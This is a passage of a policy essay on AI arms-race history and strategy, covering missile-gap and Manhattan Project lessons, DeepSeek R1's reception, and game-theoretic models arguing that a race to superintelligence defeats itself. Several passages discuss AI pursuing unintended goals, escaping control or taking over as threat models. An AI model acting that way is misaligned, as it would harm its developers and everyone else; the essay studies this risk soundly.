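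Belfield thinks the error also made the Cold War more dangerous. On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and Belfield argues that he took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield suggests that Khrushchev responded with the largest nuclear test in history and that the insult may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. It is doubtful that the test was a response to the speech, because Khrushchev had already announced it on 17 October. The link to the missile crisis is possible but hard to prove.

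### How far two cases can go

A historian could choose other cases, such as the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, which Belfield mentions. American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and made only 93 in total. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made a similar mistake when it assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning germ weapons. It built the largest germ weapons programme in history, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American one.

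The first Soviet atomic bomb is the obvious counterexample. Houghton points out that the US government, with many of the same people, overestimated the German bomb project and then badly underestimated the Soviet one. After 1945 it let its atomic intelligence organisation fall apart, and its analysts relied on speculation. So the record does not show that governments always overestimate their rivals' progress. When readers raised this objection, Belfield agreed that two cases chosen for their outcome could not establish a general pattern. He had meant to offer a cautionary tale for people to remember when told they were in a race.

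That defence is fair, and it leaves the narrower lesson that intelligence about a rival's secret technology can be wrong by years in either direction. In all four races that Belfield finds were imaginary, the mistaken side had the means to build what it feared and very little direct evidence of what its rival was doing.

### The attempt at international control

Franck and colleagues outlined two ways to control the bomb. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for weapons, or it could let countries produce nuclear fuel freely and track every pound. They insisted on inspection in either case, because no country could stake its existence on trusting another to keep a signed agreement.

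In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, oversaw the American proposal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific author. Their report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. Nuclear power and bombs require the same uranium and much of the same machinery, so inspectors would always be guessing at a country's motives. The report instead proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Countries would keep only the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. If a country seized a plant on its territory, everyone would see it and have perhaps a year to respond before that country could make bombs.

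Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. In June 1946 he told the commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union, which relied on its veto in a body where it was usually outvoted, replied that countries should ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. That July, during the talks, the Americans tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

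The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his scientists had started their first reactor five days before the vote.

Belfield blames both governments. He cites a 2021 study of the Baruch Plan by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe for the American lack of interest, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis for Stalin's paranoia. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb might have arrived a decade later, after Stalin's death in March 1953, when an agreement would have had better prospects. Both steps are speculative. British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and some government would probably have acted on that in peacetime. But it would have had less reason to hurry, and it would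 not have revealed the weapon by destroying two cities.

Critics of AI treaties can draw the opposite conclusion. The governments of 1946 had just seen what the bomb could do, and only one of them had it, yet they still failed to agree on how to control it. This history largely supports Aschenbrenner, who calls an AI treaty fanciful.

Yet the same failure counts against his own plan, and Dario Amodei's, to win a clear lead first and then offer other countries a bargain. The United States had such a lead in 1946, with a nuclear monopoly and an unmatched economy. It offered peaceful atomic energy, but Stalin preferred to build his own bomb. Safety advocates who want talks before anyone has won can reasonably cite this, since the Soviet Union refused terms that would have kept it behind.

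### Why the scientists of 1942 were not foolish

Some of Belfield's readers made the best case against him. One objected that he was judging with hindsight, whereas people in 1942 had to weigh everything that might happen, including that Hitler could get the bomb first and use it to dominate Europe or the world. Walker's research supports this objection. He judges that the German and American projects had achieved similar results until the summer of 1942, so even a perfectly informed American that spring would have seen a German project about level with his own.

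The disagreement is about how much proof a country needs before it sprints. Let *p* be the chance that a rival gets the weapon first if one's own country holds back, *L* the harm if that happens, and *C* the harm the sprint causes. Sprinting makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is a hundred times *C*, a 2 percent chance is enough. Being "highly confident" is then far too strict a standard, and most people in 1942 would have thought a Nazi monopoly at least that bad. Belfield accepts that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they knew at the time.

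But *p* can change. After Strasbourg it was close to zero, and the scientists' case for the sprint was gone. Another reader suggested that the tragedy was carrying on after that point, and Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than declining to start one. Rotblat's example shows that a scientist could conclude at the time that the case was gone, and the treatment he received helps explain why nobody followed him. He was not sure he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

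Another objection is that Stalin's agents were collecting atomic secrets during the war, so American restraint would not have kept the Soviet Union from pursuing a bomb. Belfield answers that the spies took most of what they needed from the Manhattan Project and would have had much less to steal without it. Both points are right, and they suggest that restraint would have delayed a Soviet bomb without preventing one. Secrecy didn't fully hide the project either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the West was probably working on a bomb.

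### What carries over to AI

Belfield suggests using Flyorov's method on AI by watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. He would also track government spending and the location and use of large computers. Some of this is easier than it was in 1942, because advanced chips come from a few factories and large data centres are visible from space. But while inspectors can count missile launchers in satellite images, they can't tell from those images what a data centre is computing. Of two identical data centres, one might be training a model for factory robots and the other a model meant to replace AI researchers. Acheson and Lilienthal faced the same difficulty with uranium plants, and it is worse for AI because finished models are easy to copy and there are no ore shipments to track.

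Even so, a government today can learn far more about its rival than Szilard could. That weakens Michael Kuiken's advice to assume that China may be about to surprise the United States. That assumption was reasonable in 1942, when better information was almost impossible to get. By 1961 it had led the United States to spend several years building against a Soviet force that did not exist, until a better camera exposed the mistake.

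The history also supports deciding in advance when to stop. The Manhattan Project had no rule for what should happen if the German threat disappeared, and by the time it did, careers, budgets and the war with Japan all depended on finishing. An AGI project justified by a race with China would need an agreed way to check whether China was racing and someone with the authority to act on the answer, but the commission's proposal included neither.

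The comparison fails because winning an AI race could harm the winner. A bomb has no aims of its own, so the main question in 1942 was who would hold it, and an American bomb was plainly better than a German one. An AI system that pursued goals its developers did not intend could harm them as much as anyone else, so *C*, in the terms used above, would include the disaster that the sprint was supposed to prevent. The size of *C* therefore depends on how hard control will be, which nuclear history can't settle. If any superintelligence built in haste would escape control, *C* is as large as *L*, and no evidence about a rival could justify the sprint. If control is easy, *C* is small and the reasoning of 1942 applies again. Supporters of racing can also argue that a careless rival is more likely to lose control than they are, which raises *L*.

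Szilard raced because the enemy was Hitler. One of Belfield's readers noticed that for someone who mainly fears an accident, a decent but careless developer would be just as dangerous as a wicked one. People who worry about loss of control can therefore talk themselves into racing against almost anyone, including another American company.

In 1942, some of the bomb's designers wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, whoever had set it off. Heisenberg could not promise the German leaders that it wouldn't, and Belfield counts this among the reasons they were cautious. In the United States, Bethe and his colleagues calculated that the explosion would lose energy too fast for the fire to spread. They could do this before the test because they understood the reactions involved, but nobody has been able to do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

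## DeepSeek and the claim of a Sputnik moment, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company backed by a hedge fund, released R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1's performance was "on par with OpenAI-o1", a leading American model of the same type. The company gave R1 away under a licence that let anyone alter it and sell products based on it. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and people were comparing R1 to Sputnik.

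### What DeepSeek had built

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in December 2024. V3 had learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics or programming problem, software checked which were correct, and training made the better answers in each batch more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a trial version this method alone raised accuracy on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added examples of clear reasoning and training on everyday tasks.

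OpenAI had released the first version of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek was about four months behind. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for Codeforces, where they are the percentage of human competitors the model beat.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
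| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 at mathematics and programming, trailed it in science and was much worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek tested its own models and copied o1's results from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to reach from mainland China. Some independent evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. R1 shared first place there that week with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for writing style. R1 was also far cheaper to use. VentureBeat lists its price as $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, though prices reflect profit margins as well as costs.

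### What the reported cost left out

A training cost of less than $6 million alarmed investors. The figure was for V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits what the company spent on staff and on buying chips.

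Journalists often gave V3's reported training cost as the cost of R1. Meyer (2025) did so in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, but noted that the figure excluded research. Guo and colleagues put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

Some Americans suspected DeepSeek of faking the figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks it against the usual relation between a model's size, its training data and the computing it needs. That relation gives about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The result makes the claim plausible and suggests that V3 followed the same scaling rules as other models, though the check relies on DeepSeek's own account of how much text it used.

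Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $1 billion. If the reports were right, DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many such chips as a major American laboratory, and the $6 million paid for one efficient training run on a small part of its equipment.

On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the biggest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Nusca (2025) reports in *DeepSeek* that the chip designer Broadcom fell 19 percent and Oracle, an investor in the Stargate data-centre programme, fell about 15 percent. Investors feared that good models would no longer need so many chips. Others expected cheaper AI to have so many new uses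 that demand for chips would grow. American companies' heavy spending on AI facilities that year fit the second view.

### Opposed policies from one comparison

The day before the crash, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The one-sentence post did not call for any action.

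Five days later, his colleague Alex Rampell proposed a policy in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). He recalls that the federal government answered Sputnik with "an expensive crash program", but he wants open models and light regulation rather than another such program. He thinks President Biden tried to limit computing power and open models for fear that China would copy them, and only limited America's lead. He welcomes President Trump's decision to scrap Biden's orders.

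Rampell overstates what Biden did. The 2023 order required developers to report on their largest models but did not ban open models, and Meta continued to give away its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models closed because they made money by selling access to them. Rampell's preferred policy would also help the start-ups his firm invests in, many of which build products on other companies' models.

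Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). His adviser on AI, David Sacks, said it proved Trump was right to rescind Biden's safety rules, because China had not imposed similar ones. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg had made much the same argument against regulating facial recognition. But Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, so DeepSeek had caught up while subject to regulation.

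Others wanted the government to do more. Lawmakers and technology companies called for stronger chip controls, tariffs on imported chips and clearer federal standards, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Charles Ferguson, a technology investor who also made the documentary *Inside Job*, went much further in a column in the Taipei Times (2025), calling for "an enormous public-private strategic mobilization on the scale of the Manhattan Project". Under his plan, the government would pay researchers competitive salaries, build up its own AI laboratories, fund universities, test models for safety, enforce export controls properly and stop forcing foreign graduates to leave the country.

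Ferguson invoked the Manhattan Project only for its size. He listed NATO and energy independence as equally good models, and he never mentioned AGI. He blamed the industry for much of the problem. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta had lobbied against any limits on open models, he wrote, and Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the export limits. He also noted that Andreessen had written an early web browser at a federally funded computing centre, and that the internet came from ARPA, the agency Eisenhower's administration created after Sputnik.

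Andreessen's firm, a16z, has used the Manhattan Project as a criticism. Its *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* (2026) says that "Biden's team played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers won over the world's programmers with open ones. Ferguson and a16z therefore agree that the United States is in a race with China but disagree about whether the Manhattan Project shows how to win it.

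### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Dario Amodei's essay, published on 29 January, did not use the word Sputnik. He thought the technical surprise was small. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had developed similar models about a year before V3, so matching their quality should now cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he thought would halve the cost again. He therefore considered a training cost of about an eighth of the American figure normal. His own company's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which puts DeepSeek roughly on the trend. The real news, he argued, was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

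Amodei then argued that the savings made export controls more important, because companies respond to efficiency gains by spending as much as before, or more, to train better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such systems. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI.

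Many people had taken R1 as proof that the export controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had a mixture of chips. It had probably bought some before the United States banned them, others were still legal to export, and any that had always been banned must have been smuggled. He thought smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips, but not millions. The researcher Sam Bresnick told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and could need another year or two to have a serious effect.

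This is a good argument that chips still matter, but by Amodei's own numbers, controls only delay a rival. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a country with a quarter as many chips as an equally efficient rival can train any given model about a year later. The value of that delay depends on whether a year is decisive, which depends in turn on the long-disputed question of how fast AI would improve itself. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

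404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* describes Amodei's goal as living under all-powerful American AI instead of all-powerful Chinese AI. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, drew the opposite lesson about trade, arguing that DeepSeek had exposed the failure of American "tech nationalism" and that alarmed officials were about to repeat their mistakes.

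Prospect magazine called DeepSeek "a tech pundit's Rorschach test". Amodei had argued for stronger controls a few weeks before R1's release, and Andreessen's firm had been fighting limits on open models even longer. Both used the shock to press for what they already wanted, much as supporters of federal aid to education had done after Sputnik in 1957.

### Smaller than Sputnik, or bigger

Huw Roberts, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, uses "Sputnik moment" only for a rival overtaking the United States. In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, he finds little sign that this had happened. DeepSeek had trained its models on American chips, its founder said access to chips was the company's biggest problem, and American companies could copy its methods and run them on more hardware.

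The order of events supports Roberts. The Soviet Union launched a satellite first, in 1957, and the United States followed four months later. OpenAI released a reasoning model first, and DeepSeek followed four months later, so R1 looks more like the American satellite than like Sputnik.

Roberts thinks a true Sputnik moment could come in two ways. China might use cheap AI so widely in its factories and cities that its economy pulled ahead, which Americans would notice only slowly. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, while American companies put all their resources into larger language models.

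The Soviet space program was also more secretive than DeepSeek. The Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help and kept its rockets secret, so American analysts spent years guessing how many missiles it had. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan observes that Chinese and American developers use each other's research and open software. DeepSeek published its methods along with R1, so readers could learn immediately how the model worked. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account that September in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

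Three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models at about the same time, shortly before the Lunar New Year, and Atalan thinks the government probably orchestrated the releases. The only evidence he gives is the timing, but rival companies might also have hurried to publish before a long holiday. He concludes that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet", but that the next Chinese breakthrough could be one unless the United States invests in infrastructure, encourages open models and revises its controls.

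The writer Kenan Malik argues in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2025) that the Sputnik comparison mostly revealed "American neuroses". He says R1 was cheaper and more open than existing chatbots but not more technically advanced, and he thinks people would have celebrated it without panic if an American university had built it. He is probably right about the panic, though investors had reason to worry about a cheap competitor from any country. He also thought DeepSeek had cast doubt on the strategy of building ever larger models, but American companies went on to spend more on it.

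The journalist Fareed Zakaria's *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* calls the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". He writes that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one, but that DeepSeek was a private company that had excelled cheaply in the most important technology of the future. Rampell also thought the comparison probably understated the event, because AI could become part of every product and weapon and because software spreads instantly.

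These are reasons to think that AI matters more than satellites. They would apply just as well to o1, so they don't show that R1 changed the balance between the two countries. Zakaria's point about private companies is stronger because it suggests that China could compete across a whole industry, which the Soviet Union never managed.

### Why 1957 did not repeat itself

After Sputnik, Congress paid for research, education and a space agency. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, by nearly 40 percent and the National Science Foundation by 56 percent. The economist Alex Tabarrok, writing on Marginal Revolution, contrasted the ambition of the 1950s with what he saw as "defensiveness and retreat", including high tariffs and a less welcoming attitude to foreign scientists. He asked readers why two similar challenges had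 produced such different responses.

He compares budgets that Congress passed in the 1950s with budgets that a president had only proposed. In early 2026 Congress rejected cuts on that scale and kept both agencies close to their previous funding. Still, neither received an increase comparable to the tripling of the National Science Foundation's budget after Sputnik.

Private money explains part of the difference. Tabarrok notes that big technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the whole federal government does. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a planned $500 billion investment, the week before the crash. In 1957, by contrast, the government was almost the only customer for large rockets.

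Sputnik suggested that the United States needed bigger rockets, whereas R1 was a sign that good AI could be cheap. Trump said DeepSeek's methods were "good because you don't have to spend as much money". In 2025 Washington could also try to slow its rival by withholding chips, an option it did not have against Soviet rocket builders. Tabarrok adds that some of the retreat continued older trends, so not all of it was a response to DeepSeek.

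When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its open model Kimi K2 in July 2025, commentators called it another DeepSeek moment. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that AI will reorder military power, and that the United States and Europe must reverse the decline of their defence industries. Ferguson now also worries about how AI will affect arms control.

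## Strategic arguments that a race defeats itself, 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would endanger even the winner. They grant the assumptions behind the case for racing and try to show that these make a race a bad idea. When DeepSeek's R1 came out a month later, most people who called it a Sputnik moment assumed that the United States should win the race and argued only about how.

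Their argument therefore doesn't depend on whether China is racing or how soon superintelligence will arrive. Someone who rejects one of the assumptions can avoid the argument's conclusion, but then needs another reason to race.

### What a racer has to believe

Katzke and Futerman start from the belief that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require the state's military power to jump very quickly, because if it grew gradually, rivals could keep up with their own projects or see what was coming and intervene. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state can't easily dictate terms to a country that can still destroy several of its cities.

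The argument is about superintelligence, because AGI might not meet these conditions. AGI could strengthen a country mainly by spreading through its economy, in which case the country that used it best might gain more than the one that built it first.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. Political scientists call this view of states' motives defensive realism. The case for racing depends on similar assumptions, because a Chinese government that saw no military value in superintelligence would have little reason to rush to build it.

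### How the winner could lose

If both assumptions are true, China's leaders would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner had described how superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and Dario Amodei had hoped for an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman point out that such plans give China and Russia good reason to worry. A government that expected permanent subordination might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. It would want to avoid all-out nuclear war, but might risk a cyberattack or a limited strike. In one war game Katzke and Futerman cite, players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

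The United States could avoid this danger if China did not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the electricity, chips and researchers would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. China might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race, but in that case the race would be too close for the United States to have the lead that is supposed to give it time for safety.

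Espionage makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps pace and the project gains little. If American security stops them, China may see force as its only remaining option. That risk complicates the case for locking down the laboratories, otherwise the safest-looking part of Aschenbrenner's plan.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since spies might get only part of the work and China might not know how far behind it was. The late 1940s also provide some evidence against it, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly and a rival who wanted to end it, but did not attack the Soviet bomb programme. But American intelligence thought a Soviet bomb was years away, and a government that expected to lose within months might act differently. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter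 version of the paper, stresses what came after the monopoly. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

Even a project that avoided war might lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is, but they argue that seeking a decisive advantage makes loss of control both more likely and more harmful. An uncontrolled system that could defeat every army would also threaten its own developers. To be decisive, the system would also have to be far ahead of every other advanced AI, which suggests extremely rapid progress, perhaps through automated research. Methods that controlled one generation might fail on the next, and developers would have little time to find better ones.

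The last danger is to democracy at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project director or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think such a system should refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should, but working out how to build and govern it would take time and public debate, which a secret crash programme would not allow.

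This is a serious objection to racing for the sake of liberal democracy. It makes winning less valuable, but losing would be no less frightening, because a superintelligence under Chinese control would be at least as hard for Americans to hold to account.

### The arithmetic of restraint

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each country prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They give each country a payoff of 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

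They don't claim danger alone makes governments cooperate. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build the superintelligence. Restraint becomes attractive only if each side can expect the other to hold back too.

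Whether the game is a trust dilemma depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, joint restraint is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100 for each side. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time and so averages 0. The table gives the average result for one country at two levels of risk.

| Situation | Catastrophe risk: 5% with one racer, 10% with two | Catastrophe risk: 15% with one racer, 20% with two |
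|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 |
| Only the other races | 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5 | 0.85 × (−10) − 0.15 × 100 = −23.5 |
| Both race | 0.90 × 0 − 0.10 × 100 = −10 | 0.80 × 0 − 0.20 × 100 = −20 |

At the lower risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4.5 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −10 instead of −14.5 if the other races. Both therefore race and get −10, although both would have got 0 by holding back. At the higher risk, the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each does best by matching the other. If its rival holds back, a country gets 0 by holding back too and −6.5 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −20 by racing too and −23.5 by holding back.

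The change comes when racing alone is worth the same as joint restraint. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe with one racer, this happens when 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 0, which gives *p* = 10/110, or about 9 percent.

Katzke and Futerman write as if any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political collapse would make both countries prefer restraint. The example shows that this is too strong, because both countries still race when the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, which is hardly negligible. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the three dangers add up, or that a catastrophe is much more than ten times as bad as losing. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 1 percent. But then the argument depends on how likely and how bad the dangers are, as well as on the assumptions that racers already accept.

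### How competition erodes safety

The example fixes the risk of catastrophe in advance, but in practice developers choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

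A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters a lot compared with taking risks.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1-in-*n* case where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when safety *s* equals *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

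The formulas for the other cases are longer. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble might succeed. A team will cut safety to have a chance if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind. Reducing enmity to *e* = 0.5 lowers the two-team risk from 33 to 19 percent when teams know only their own capability, and from 42 to 23 percent when they know everyone's.

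More teams generally mean more danger, but there is an exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, additional teams can slightly reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out the option of not competing. It partly supports both sides of the argument about a Manhattan Project. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to do. In the model, when every team's capability is public, a leader with a large enough margin takes full precautions, as Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would. But a merger meant to defeat China could also increase enmity between the two countries, which raises the risk again.

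### The self-interest argument

In *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also ask whether racing serves a country's own interests. They list five ways that AI might kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI with the wrong goals could take over, or the people controlling obedient AI could misuse it. A country could start a war to stop a rival's project. Many smaller disruptions could add up until society broke down, or competition could push people to gradually hand over decisions to AI until they had no control.

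Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first danger. Addressing the others would also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however fast the technology moves. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, could weaken if AI helped one country find another's submarines, or if faster military decisions left no time for a call on a hotline. A race would make it harder to negotiate an agreement to prevent that.

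Supporters of rapid development answer that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simple model of AI safety, developers stay safe only if they never build a system more capable than they can handle. Tests can warn them that they are about to cross that line, but the warning is of little use if competition prevents them from stopping.

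Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, as *The Manhattan Trap* had accepted. A very large lead might be decisive even if a small one is not. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping such a lead would be hard, because rivals could steal a model or sabotage its successor. An intelligence explosion could widen the lead, but they argue it would also raise the chance that nobody stayed in control of the AI.

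They revise the payoffs in their original prisoner's dilemma to match. Because of the extra risks, they lower the payoff for two racers from 2 to 1. With this change alone, each country still does better by racing. Because of their doubts about a decisive advantage, they also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint. They then raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

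| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for holding back | 5 | 0 |
| Payoff for racing | 3 | 1 |

The result depends on the judgement that joint restraint is better than winning alone, which most advocates of racing would dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the loser's payoff at 0, although their doubts about a decisive advantage should also make losing less terrible. Raising that payoff would strengthen their case.

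They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because an American race would make China more likely to race by convincing Beijing that restraint was hopeless. That March, Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) had similarly argued that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress.

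### How much checking is enough

In a trust dilemma, restraint is a country's better choice only if it is sure enough that the other is also holding back. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint is worth 10*r* and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is better whenever *r* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Because this threshold is low, Katzke and Futerman think that verification, the means of checking that countries keep an agreement, could be far from perfect and still work.

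In the illustrative example, if the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two, restraint is better only if *r* is above 35 percent. If the risks are 10 and 15 percent, just past the point where the game becomes a trust dilemma, *r* has to be above 80 percent. Weak verification is therefore enough only when both sides think racing is very dangerous.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to confirm compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a country's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are easiest when military uses of a technology look different from civilian ones and the technology isn't deeply integrated into the economy.

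AI in general fails both tests, as Katzke and Futerman admit, but they think a superintelligence project would pass. It would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and because nobody has built superintelligence yet, no economy depends on it. Countries could keep their military AI in separate buildings so that inspectors learned less about it. Satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features on the chips could make up for one another's weaknesses.

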